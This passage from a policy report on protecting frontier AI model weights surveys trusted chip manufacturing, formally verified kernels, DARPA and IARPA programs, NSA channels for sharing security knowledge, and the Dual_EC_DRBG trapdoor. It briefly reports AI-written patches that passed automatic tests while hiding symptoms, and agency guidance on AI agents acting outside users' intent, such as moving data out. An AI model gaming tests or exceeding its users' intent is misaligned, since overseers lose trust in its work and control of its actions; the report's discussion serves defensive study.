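The older arrangements continue. In 2023 the department gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion, with $17.3 million to start, according to GlobalFoundries (2023). IBM has also returned, though it has no factories of its own. AFCEA's *Department of Defense Contracts Semiconductors* describes a contract worth up to $576 million for IBM to set up a trusted enclave inside a commercial plant, using an "evidence-based" approach.

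TSMC has begun making accelerators in the United States too. In October 2025, it and NVIDIA showed the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's factory in Arizona. Such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging at the time. Making the wafer in Arizona gives foreign governments fewer opportunities to interfere with fabrication, but Coleman's panel considered fabrication one of the least risky stages and packaging one of the riskiest.

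### Defense orders beside AI orders

The government has less influence over accelerator makers than its budget might suggest, because it buys few chips and mostly older ones.

| | GlobalFoundries' defense contract | Leading AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Newest generation | 12 nanometers | 4 nanometers (Blackwell) and 3 nanometers (Rubin) |
| Main place of manufacture | United States | Taiwan |
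| Annual business | At most $310 million on average | About $90 billion for TSMC as a whole in 2024 |
| Wafers for an example order | About 16 | More than 3,000 |

The contract's ceiling averages out to about 1.25 days of TSMC's 2024 revenue per year. About half of that revenue came from high-performance computing, which includes accelerators, and the rest came from phone chips and other products.

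The wafer figures compare a hypothetical weapons program that needs 10,000 one-square-centimeter chips with an AI company that buys 100,000 Blackwell accelerators. A standard wafer holds about 640 of the small chips or about 60 of Blackwell's large dies, and each accelerator needs two dies. The figures ignore defective chips, which would increase both orders.

An AI company therefore has buying power that the Defense Department lacks. If several large buyers asked NVIDIA and TSMC for security evidence, the suppliers would have a commercial reason to provide it. But AI companies buy too many chips to use methods that need much manual work on each one.

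### Which methods would work for an accelerator

The existing Trusted Foundry cannot make a competitive accelerator, because its newest process is several generations too old. Secure Enclave might remove that obstacle, but it is for government chips, and a chipmaker would have to redesign its accelerator for Intel's process. Split manufacturing is an even worse fit, because a 12-nanometer factory cannot print the lowest wires of a 3-nanometer chip, and if it added only the upper wires, the first foundry would see more of the design.

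Checks at the design stage are the most practical. A chipmaker could review licensed blocks, control access to its design files and compare the final layout with the approved design, and it would need to do this only once for each product. Production data from the foundry and packaging plant could add evidence, if TSMC and its customers agreed on who may see it. Buyers could also pay an independent laboratory to image sample chips, which would help detect a Trojan present in every chip but would be unlikely to catch a few substituted ones.

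Loading sensitive features late, as in the GPS project, could also help. If the chipmaker installed identity keys and firmware at a guarded site after packaging, fewer people in the supply chain could steal or replace them. The chip would still need protection during shipping, and a Trojan already in the circuits could leak the keys later.

None of these methods would give strong assurance that an SL5 attacker had not inserted a Trojan somewhere in a complete accelerator. Similarly, a working group of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA 2017) judged it infeasible to use only trusted chips in the most advanced military systems. It recommended a "wrap & monitor" strategy, in which trusted chips surround the untrusted ones and monitor them.

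A small trusted chip could help protect AI weights by enforcing the SL5 draft's limit on how fast data leaves the enclave. It would not need the accelerator's speed, so a 12-nanometer process should be good enough, and engineers could inspect and verify the chip far more thoroughly than the accelerator. However, it could not stop a compromised accelerator from leaking data by radio or hiding small pieces of the weights in legitimate answers.

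## Research on proving and restructuring software

A chip that matches its design can still run insecure software. In a data center that holds model weights, the software includes the host processors' operating systems, the accelerators' drivers and the program that serves the model. Much of this software has full control of the machine. The Linux kernel alone has about 24 million lines, nearly all in C, and a flaw in one part can expose everything else in memory. DARPA has funded work on proving small critical parts correct, translating C into a safer language, and dividing large programs so that a break-in stays in one part.

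No single remedy would be enough. *Compartmentalization and Privilege Management (CPM)* (Shrobe, 2023), a DARPA presentation to prospective contractors, sorts serious Linux kernel flaws by which remedy would have prevented their exploitation. Only memory safety, which keeps a program within the memory it may use, would have worked for 34 percent of the flaws, and only division into compartments would have worked for 40 percent. Either would have worked for another 13 percent, and neither for the remaining 13 percent. Translating the whole kernel into a memory-safe language would therefore have left more than half of these flaws exploitable. The figures come from a 2022 study that Shrobe co-wrote.

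### A kernel with a proof of its code

The best-known proof of working system software is for seL4, a microkernel built by Australian researchers. A microkernel contains only the parts of an operating system that need full control of the processor, and everything else runs as ordinary programs. The A1 rating of the 1980s required proof of a system's design. The seL4 team also proved that about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code were correct, and assumed the same of the rest, which starts the kernel.

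The team's paper, *seL4*, uses a tiny program to show why testing is not enough. If x is less than y, the program divides x by y, and otherwise it divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line without an error. But if x is −1 and y is 0, the program divides by zero. A proof has to cover every possible input, so it would expose the error.

The researchers described the kernel at three levels:

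1. An abstract specification states what each operation does. For scheduling, it says only that the kernel picks some program that is ready to run.
2. An executable specification adds how the kernel does it, for example by taking programs in order of priority.
3. The C code does the same thing efficiently.

The researchers then proved that each level does only what the level above it allows, and the program Isabelle/HOL checked every step. While proving that the C code matched the executable specification, they found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been caught by testing and other methods.

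The proof of the seL4 kernel ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on general tools and libraries and 11 on seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only two and a half person-years. Over those 11 person-years, each person verified about three lines of C per working day, about the same rate as specialists managed in the Orange Book era. The team expected the proof of a similar kernel to take about 6 person-years.

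Changes could also take a lot of work. One feature altered less than 5 percent of the code, but redoing the proof took about a person-year because the feature broke assumptions throughout the kernel. At the rate of the original proof, proving the Linux kernel would take about 35,000 person-years. DARPA therefore looked for ways to protect a large system by proving only a small part of it.

### Attacking verified drones

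DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program tested this idea on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three 18-month phases, each ending with an attack by a red team of professional hackers. The red team had the source code and design documents but could not touch the hardware.

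| Test | Attackers' access | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Vehicles, source code and documents | Six weeks | Serious flaws in every vehicle; attackers took over the quadcopter in flight |
| Quadcopter after phase 1 | Source code and documents; wireless attacks only | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Both aircraft after phase 2 | The same, plus administrator rights in the part running Linux | Six weeks | Attackers could not leave that part or disrupt flight |
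| Helicopter in flight, February 2017 | Hostile camera software and an infected USB stick | One flight | Some subsystems compromised; flight unaffected |

To secure the quadcopter, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. They also proved that the aircraft would ignore any command that was malformed or lacked the right credentials.

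*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers, who did most of the work on the helicopter, kept some of its old software. They first put the existing Linux system into a virtual machine, a simulated computer, running on seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the system into isolated parts with limited connections between them. They then rewrote the critical parts, such as communications and cryptography, and left the camera software on Linux. An attacker who controlled the camera could send false images but could not read or change the memory of the critical parts.

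The phase 2 test is strong evidence that this kind of containment works, because the attackers began inside the system and could run any code they liked. DARPA goes too far in comparing the rewritten software as a whole to a mathematical theorem, because Ivory prevents memory errors but does not prove that a program does the right thing. Six weeks is short compared with the years an SL5 attacker would have.

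The hackers were mainly trying to take control of an aircraft, whereas a weight thief wants to read a secret. The seL4 researchers have also proved that, in a suitably configured system, one part cannot learn anything about another without permission. But the proof does not cover timing, so a hostile program might still infer secrets from how long operations take.

A data center could use the same structure. A verified kernel could isolate the software that serves the model from the much smaller program that controls what leaves the enclave. This resembles RAND's plan to verify the protocols between the parts of its proposed facility.

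HACMS produced tools that anyone can use, and DARPA later applied them to satellites and self-driving military trucks. Fisher and colleagues hoped military buyers would start requiring proofs, which would give contractors a reason to learn the methods and then use them in civilian products. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that Congress went only as far as telling the Defense Department to study the methods.

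### Making proof part of ordinary engineering

HACMS relied on experts for its proofs, and Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 such experts in the world. A later program, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), aims to let ordinary software engineers use formal proof and to reduce the work of repairing proofs after a program changes, which took so much effort for seL4. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month program in three phases, with a red team and an independent evaluator.

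PROVERS was under way by October 2024, when Cofer (2024) presented the plans of a team at the defense contractor Collins Aerospace in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*. The program should end by April 2028 if it keeps to schedule. DARPA has not said how much effort the tools save. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported running existing software on the seL4 kernel without changing that software's source code, which suggests that the kernel itself has become easier to adopt.

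Nevo wants similar methods for frontier AI, but DARPA designed PROVERS for military systems, whose software changes much more slowly than an AI company's.

### Translating C into Rust

In April 2023, DARPA (2023) considered it "impossibly time-consuming" to rewrite billions of lines of existing software in safer languages. Fifteen months later, DARPA (2024) announced a program to automate such rewriting, Translating All C to Rust (TRACTOR). DARPA attributed the timing to advances in large language models and the growing use of Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory.

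Rust also lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe", which turns off some of these checks. A literal translation that relies on unsafe sections is easy but nearly useless, because the old errors can survive in them. *CRISP & CLEAR*, a page by Galois, one of the program's contractors, says existing translation tools produce this kind of code and that AI used alone makes unpredictable mistakes. In ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*, TRACTOR's manager, Dan Wallach, said chatbots' translations were "often very good, but not always". Models have improved since then, but a data center's operators would still need to know which translations were wrong.

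TRACTOR's teams combine AI with conventional program analysis and aim to produce the kind of code a skilled Rust programmer would write. One team of four universities received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the tools and publishes the benchmarks. It is not yet clear how well the tools handle very large programs.

### Dividing software into compartments

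DARPA's Compartmentalization and Privilege Management (CPM) program is designed to limit how far attackers can go once they get in. DARPA planned it for fiscal years 2024 through 2027, starting with the operating system and moving on to applications. CPM's tools are meant to divide millions of lines of code automatically, down to individual functions, whereas HACMS engineers divided the helicopter's software into a few large parts by hand.

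Shrobe describes one approach, in which a tool runs a program on many legitimate tasks and records which data each instruction uses. It groups instructions and data that belong together, then blocks access that it never observed. If the test runs missed something legitimate, the finished program will break. Analyzing the code without running it tends to allow too much access instead. CPM's teams are trying to combine the two methods.

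By the end of the program, DARPA wants the tools to block more than 85 percent of attacks, slow the processor by less than 5 percent and finish their analysis within a day. The tools should require people to annotate less than 0.2 percent of the code, which would still be up to 48,000 lines for the Linux kernel.

Some evidence suggests the approach can work. Roessler, Atayde and colleagues (2021), in *µSCOPE*, predicted that compartments could remove up to 99.8 percent of the unnecessary access inside Linux with a 15 percent slowdown. They based this on measurements of the kernel's behavior, and DARPA has published little about how close its own tools have come. Shrobe thought compartments would need hardware support to run fast enough, and named CHERI and Dover's design as candidates. Another contractor is trying to use ordinary commercial hardware, according to Charles River Analytics'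 *CACHE*. An AI company could adopt that version sooner, since no CHERI server processor is on sale.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in existing software. It began in 2023 with the health research agency ARPA-H as a partner. It drew 42 teams, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the teams' systems in the final ran for about 143 hours without human help on 53 tasks drawn from widely used C and Java programs. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws. A correct patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Teams earned less for late answers and were penalized for frequent mistakes.

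Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, or 68 percent of all those planted, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had patched 25 percent. The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, but Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12.

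DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Such a system is therefore cheap to run, but the figure almost certainly excludes the two years of work spent building one. Many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Reliability decided much of the ranking, since several systems broke down during the final. Some members of Zhang's group belonged to the winning team, but they also describe its failures.

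The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for putting the technology into real software. Four teams released their systems as open source on the day of the announcement, and the others followed. Zhang and colleagues warn that the systems need large cloud setups that small software projects cannot afford. The expense would matter much less to an AI company checking its own code.

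### How AI changes the costs

AI has made it very cheap to write a repair, but not to check one. Zhang and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, an input that triggered each of the 63 flaws and asked for patches. The model fees came to about $120, or less than $2 per flaw. Experts then spent a person-week checking the results, which must have cost far more. They rejected 20 of the 53 patches that had passed every automatic test, because some hid the symptom without fixing the cause and others changed what the program did. The best contest systems did better, with 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong. These error rates come from 2025 models, and Zhang and colleagues note a large jump in ability early in 2026.

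Large rewrites are also hard to verify. Rust's compiler can check most of a program translated into Rust for memory errors, but it cannot check whether the program still behaves like the original. As AI makes translation cheaper, confirming this accounts for a larger share of a rewrite's cost.

Proof should benefit more from AI, because a machine checks the result. The part of Isabelle/HOL that accepts or rejects a proof is small, so engineers do not have to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. DARPA says an earlier project showed that AI could help write and maintain proofs, but gives no figure for the savings. If AI had done nine-tenths of the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4, the proof work left for people would have been less than half the effort of designing and writing the kernel. Proof would then be practical for many more components, although people would still have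 to decide what to prove.

### Wrong specifications, hardware faults and people

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may itself be wrong. A specification for protecting model weights is especially hard to write. Every answer a model gives depends on its weights, so a rule that no information about the weights may leave the enclave would forbid all answers. The specification has to allow some information out, and engineers have to decide how much is safe.

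Proofs also rest on assumptions. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. The testing found none in the verified part.

Both HACMS and the original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware works correctly. A Trojan in the processor could break the isolation that seL4 provides. Neither a kernel on the host nor CHERI can protect an accelerator's memory. The original seL4 proof also covered only a single processor core, while servers have dozens.

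Software can limit the harm that some insiders do. In the last HACMS demonstration, malware loaded by a maintenance worker could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area. But an employee with authority to replace the kernel, or Sanctum's security monitor, could remove the protection it provides.

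## How intelligence-agency security research reaches private companies

DARPA generally wants outsiders to use its results. Intelligence agencies are more selective about what they share, because a published defense can show an adversary how the agency attacks or what it fears. Some of their work has still reached ordinary products, and software from one NSA research project now runs on billions of phones.

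### What the agencies know

Intelligence agencies can be decades ahead of the public in security research, as they were in studying the signals that electronic equipment leaks. In 1943, a Bell Labs engineer noticed that an encrypting teletype produced spikes on an oscilloscope across the room, and that the spikes revealed the message. To convince the Army, Bell's engineers picked up the signals from a building about 80 feet away and recovered roughly three-quarters of the text. The Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published a similar attack on computer screens in 1985. The NSA did not declassify its account of the wartime discovery until 2007.

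The agencies also make tamper-resistant devices and encryptors for top-secret traffic. They can sometimes watch foreign hackers prepare an operation, while a company sees only what reaches its own network. The SL5 draft uses what it can of this knowledge.

| Need | Standard or rule in the SL5 draft | What a company can get | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure rooms | ICD 705 | Construction rules | Official accreditation |
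| Low-emission equipment | TEMPEST/1-92 | Redacted test procedures | Emission limits |
| Shielded racks | NSA 94-106 | Specification and commercial builders | Little that a builder needs |
| Encrypted links | Two encryptors from different suppliers | Commercial encryptors | Type 1 encryptors |
| Anti-tamper | No agency standard | General goals | Many of the methods |

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705 covers the rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues adapt, the walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure that muffles speech. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and people enter through interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if classified material is stored in approved containers, or within 5 if it is out in the open. A running AI server can't go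 in a safe, so a data center would presumably need the 5-minute response.

A company can follow all these rules, but it can't get the government's inspector to accredit its room. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits it, and that person may not know how spies have defeated such rooms before.

The public version of TEMPEST/1-92 omits the emission limits that equipment must meet, and the draft cites both emission standards from unofficial copies on private websites. A company can therefore measure how well a rack blocks signals, but can't tell whether the server inside would pass the government's test. Under the draft, companies choose anti-tamper mechanisms based on their own risk assessments, probably because the agencies have published no suitable standard.

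### Publishing code: SELinux

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) is the clearest case of NSA research reaching the mass market. On an ordinary Linux machine, an attacker who gains administrator rights can read nearly every file. SELinux labels each program and file, and the kernel blocks any access that a written policy doesn't allow, even by programs running with administrator rights.

Suppose a data center labels its weights "weights" and the program that runs the model "model server". One rule allows the model server to read the weights, but no rule allows the web server to, so an attacker who takes over the web server still can't read them.

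Type enforcement came from the government-funded LOCK system. In the 1990s, NSA researchers developed it further with the Secure Computing Corporation and the University of Utah, on experimental operating systems that hardly anyone used. They separated the security policy from the code that enforces it, so customers could write their own rules. Products designed to the earlier Orange Book standard instead had military classification levels built in.

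The NSA then moved the design to Linux and published the code, called SELinux, in December 2000. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, declined to adopt it because other security projects had competing designs, and asked for a general interface that any of them could use. NSA researchers helped build one, and SELinux became part of the main Linux kernel in 2003. The first SELinux policy in Red Hat's free version of Linux was so strict that ordinary programs broke, so the company switched to one that mainly confined network services. Red Hat turned SELinux on by default in its business version in 2005. Google added SELinux to Android in 2013 and enforced it throughout the system a year later.

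SELinux succeeded partly because nobody had to buy a special product. Linux companies had their own reasons to distribute and maintain it. Outsiders could also read all of its code, which mattered because it came from a spy agency. But nearly 30 years passed between the first paper on type enforcement and its full use in Android. SELinux also still depends on the kernel to enforce it, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel can switch the protection off.

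### Patents and joint research

The NSA also licenses patents to companies. Since 1986, federal laboratories have been able to sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment and knowledge but no money, and the company can obtain rights to the resulting inventions. For example, an AI company and an agency could use one to develop a tamper-sensing server rack.

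Sensitive methods are hard to transfer through either patents or joint agreements. A patent makes an invention public, so an agency won't publish one for a technique it wants to hide. The government can also keep an application secret. William Friedman, the Army's chief codebreaker, applied for a patent on a cipher machine in 1933, and the patent office issued it in 2000. A joint agreement avoids immediate publication, but the agency must still be willing to allow the result in a commercial product.

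### Commercial Solutions for Classified

Government offices used to need NSA-certified encryptors to send classified data, and these took years to develop. In the early 2010s, the NSA introduced Commercial Solutions for Classified, which permits commercial products if an office uses two layers of encryption. It works as follows:

1. The NSA publishes blueprints for common tasks, such as linking two sites or protecting stored data.
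2. Vendors submit products to approved laboratories for testing and agree with the NSA to fix any flaws. The NSA lists the products that qualify.
3. A government office chooses products for two independent layers, builds the system and registers it with the NSA.

If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of breaking each of two layers, and the chances are independent, the chance of breaking both is 1 in 10,000. The SL5 draft takes its two-encryptor rule from this program.

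Encryptors from different suppliers may still rely on the same mathematics, which is now a practical concern. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. An SL5 facility would need those newer standards in both encryptors.

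An AI company can read the blueprints and buy the listed products. But the program serves government systems, so a company can't register a purely private network or get the NSA's approval and classified risk assessments for it. The program is still probably the most useful channel for a company that needs better encryption now. It also avoids the Orange Book's problem of tiny production runs, because vendors sell the same products to ordinary customers.

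### Classified briefings and hostile testing

An agency can warn a company about an attacker without publishing anything if some of the company's staff have security clearances. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* recommends classified threat briefings for AI developers, modeled on those for critical infrastructure. It also proposes a center where AI companies could share information about attacks.

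After a classified briefing, cleared employees can't repeat the details to uncleared engineers, who may be the ones who have to fix the weakness. They may also struggle to justify an expensive redesign to colleagues who can't see the evidence. Agencies partly address this by releasing technical signs of an attack, such as the addresses hackers use, without explaining how they found them.

Red-team testing can transfer knowledge more directly. If NSA hackers broke into an AI company's data center during a test, the company would learn about a real weakness without the NSA having to explain its secret methods. But the hackers might hold back their best techniques to avoid exposing them, so passing the test would not prove that the facility had reached SL5.

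Most of the testing the government has announced concerns what AI models can do, not how well companies protect them. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered classified tests of models' hacking ability and gave the NSA's director final say over which models are "covered". Developers may choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to every model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not say whether any developer had provided an unreleased model.

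Defense One notes that "access" could mean using the company's own service or running a version inside a government system. The second arrangement could create another copy of the weights to protect. The order requires safeguards against leaks and insiders but does not set a security level for them.

### NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023. Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center* quotes a report that the center followed an NSA study of the threat of theft and sabotage to AI models. The center has since become the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's official mission covers national security systems and defense contractors, so an AI company without defense work is not one of its main customers.

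The NSA's public guidance on AI reflects this mission. According to the NSA, the center led its first publication in April 2024, which advised defense users on running AI systems built by others. In May 2025, it published guidance on protecting the data used to train and operate AI. In April 2026, the NSA joined Australia's cyber agency and others in publishing advice on AI agents (NSA, 2026).

Two later publications matter more to AI developers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that companies in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights. In October, the center and other agencies published ten practices to prepare for, detect and contain incidents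 in which AI agents act outside their users' intent during training or testing, for instance by moving sensitive data out (NSA, 2026). A company could use this advice but would still lack the emission limits and anti-tamper methods.

Congress and the White House have asked for more. A bill introduced in June 2025 would have had the NSA write a "playbook" against the theft of advanced AI. According to Congress.wiki (2025), it mentioned model weights and called for a study of highly secure AI systems built by the government. Congress passed a shorter version that December. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires guidance against theft by hostile states, but it sets no deadline, omits the study of government-built systems and allows the NSA to share the guidance in classified form.

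The broadest mandate is the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026. It gave the NSA and several departments 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, data center security, and research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". That covers much of what SL5 needs from government. The deadline passed on October 3, and by early December the NSA appeared to have published neither an account of these partnerships nor the guidance Congress required. Some of this may be classified, so the public list probably understates what the center has given to AI companies.

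### IARPA's research on protected computing and emissions

Besides its work on chips, IARPA has funded three programs that address gaps in weight security. Its results are easier to obtain than the NSA's operational methods because many of its contractors are universities and companies that publish.

The Virtuous User Environment program (VirtUE), which began in 2017, tried to make office computing safer in a commercial cloud. An employee normally reads email and uses administrative tools from one account, so a malicious email attachment may reach those tools. VirtUE's teams gave each of a user's roles its own small virtual machine with only the software that role needed. Software that does only one job behaves predictably, which makes an intrusion easier to spot. Some teams released their prototypes as open source, but none seems to have become a widely used product. An AI company could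 use the same approach to separate its engineers' email from the systems that approve code for the weight enclave.

HECTOR (Homomorphic Encryption Computing Techniques with Overhead Reduction) worked on computing with encrypted data. In a simplified example, someone wants a server to add 7 and 5 without seeing either number. They add the secret numbers 100 to the 7 and 200 to the 5, then send the server 107 and 205. The server returns the sum, 312, and they subtract 300 to get 12.

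Real systems must also multiply encrypted numbers, which makes them far more complicated and often thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. HECTOR's teams developed programming languages and compilers so that people without training in cryptography could write such programs. Some of their published compilers also arrange encrypted calculations more efficiently. If a frontier model could run this way, someone who stole the data on its accelerators would get only encrypted weights. The slowdown still rules out running a frontier model this way, though the method might protect a small, especially sensitive calculation.

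IARPA's Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems (SCISRS) program, begun in 2021, aimed to detect suspicious radio signals near secure facilities, including hidden transmissions, signals that imitate ordinary ones, and unintended emissions from equipment. The researchers used software to learn the normal radio environment and flag departures from it. In an AI data center, such a monitor could complement shielding by detecting a planted bug or a server that had started transmitting. IARPA has published little about how often the detectors miss signals or raise false alarms, so it is hard to tell how well they would work against an SL5 attacker.

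### The case for and against release

Agencies have reason to keep defensive knowledge secret, because explaining a defense can reveal the attack it stops. In the 1970s, IBM designed a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard with advice from the NSA, and critics suspected that its unexplained internal tables hid a weakness. In 1990, two Israeli researchers published a powerful method for attacking ciphers and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. An IBM designer later revealed that the company had known about the method in 1974 but had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, to avoid teaching it to other countries.

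The same cipher also shows why companies worry about the agency's motives. The NSA persuaded IBM to accept a key of only 56 bits, and by 1998 a specially built machine could find a key in less than three days. The agency had strengthened the cipher against an attack that others might discover, but left the key short enough that an organization with huge computing resources could search for it.

Keeping a flaw secret can also backfire. The NSA had a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and used it for years without telling the company about the flaw. After someone stole the tool, Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and an anonymous group published the tool a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 computers. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, and published its rules that November. It has no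 comparable public process for deciding whether to release an anti-tamper method or an emission limit.

The discovery of encryption weaknesses in 2026 reversed the usual flow of sensitive information from intelligence agencies to companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to VandeHei. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared China could steal it. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported on December 7 that all three had paused, and that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for such sensitive work and a first look at any important findings.

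A good argument for the pause is that the companies cannot yet protect their own results from a state. The pause also gave organizations more time to replace weak encryption, and the NSA issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected. A standing right for the NSA to see results first would be more troubling, because it would learn of weaknesses before the public could fix them and its codebreakers would have an obvious reason to delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

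### Dual_EC_DRBG and the problem of trust

The best-documented reason to distrust NSA security advice is a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the encrypted traffic without breaking the cipher.

The generator uses two fixed, public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but experts considered it infeasible to work backwards and find the number. The generator holds a secret number, s, and does two things at each step:

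- It outputs the first coordinate of sQ, with 16 bits removed.
- It replaces s with the first coordinate of sP.

Suppose the person who chose the points also knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover sQ from one output by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying the result by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which contains the generator's next secret number. After using a little more output to confirm the right guess, that person can predict every later number.

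The NSA supplied the points P and Q without explaining how it had chosen them, and NIST included the generator in a 2006 standard. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2007. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but products needed the NSA's points to get government certification. In 2013, the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden appeared to confirm a deliberate weakness. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

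Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knew d, but others have exploited the trapdoor design. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with a different Q. In 2012, intruders replaced that Q with one of their own, which could have let them read customers' encrypted traffic until Juniper discovered the change in 2015.

The affair also made it harder for the NSA to offer help. When it proposed two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, as an international standard, experts from several allied countries resisted. The standards body rejected the ciphers in 2018, although researchers had found no trapdoor in either. The NSA's new powers may make AI companies more reluctant to accept its help, because a company that invites the agency in to improve its security may also be showing its systems to a regulator. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several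 unreleased models, although the June order did not authorize mandatory licensing.

Several remedies can reduce the need for trust. Designers can derive an algorithm's fixed numbers by a public procedure, so that nobody can choose them for a hidden purpose. After the scandal, an outside panel told NIST to build enough expertise to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST later chose its quantum-resistant algorithms through an open international competition. These reforms work well for mathematics that anyone can inspect.

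In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended a more drastic change, which was to separate the NSA's defenders from its spies. The government did not do it, and in 2016 the NSA merged its main defensive and spying directorates. A similar promise of independence for the NSA's evaluation center was dropped in the 1980s. Separation would reduce the conflict of interest, but it could also cut the defenders off from what the spies learn about attacks, which is the main reason to ask the NSA for help.

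An AI company can protect itself by never relying on an agency's component alone. If it became eligible for an NSA-certified encryptor, it could first encrypt its traffic with a commercial device from an unrelated supplier. A trapdoor in the NSA-certified device would then expose only encrypted traffic. This is harder with anti-tamper devices, because publishing their designs might help an attacker defeat them. Independent experts with clearances could inspect the devices for the company, but they could not tell it everything they found, so the company would have to trust them.

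## Federal standards, procurement rules and test facilities for AI data centers

The NSA's security center works mainly for national security systems and defense contractors. Other federal agencies have begun to address AI data centers more broadly through standards, contracts and research funding. Companies can ignore standards, and contract terms bind only those that want the government's business. Research is slower, but it can produce protections that are not yet on the market.

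### The AI Action Plan

Much of the current work on standards goes back to the *2025 AI Action Plan*, a list of policy recommendations that the White House issued in July 2025. One recommendation concerns data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies, which will probably use AI on some of their most sensitive data. The plan says these data centers must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. It assigns the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to write the technical standards with industry.

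A separate item directs several agencies, including CAISI, to work with leading AI developers to protect the companies' own technology from hackers, insiders and other threats. It does not set a level of protection or call for a standard. The plan is therefore much stricter about sites where the government runs a model than about sites where a company trains it. Since both may hold the same weights, a thief would choose whichever is easier to steal from.

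The plan also recommends offering federal land for data centers and keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of them. It has no budget of its own, so any money has to come from Congress or funds the agencies already have.

### NIST's draft analysis

NIST's response so far is Special Publication 800-239, a draft by Yang Guo of NIST and Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI. NIST published it on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines. They examine how AI data centers differ from scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance.

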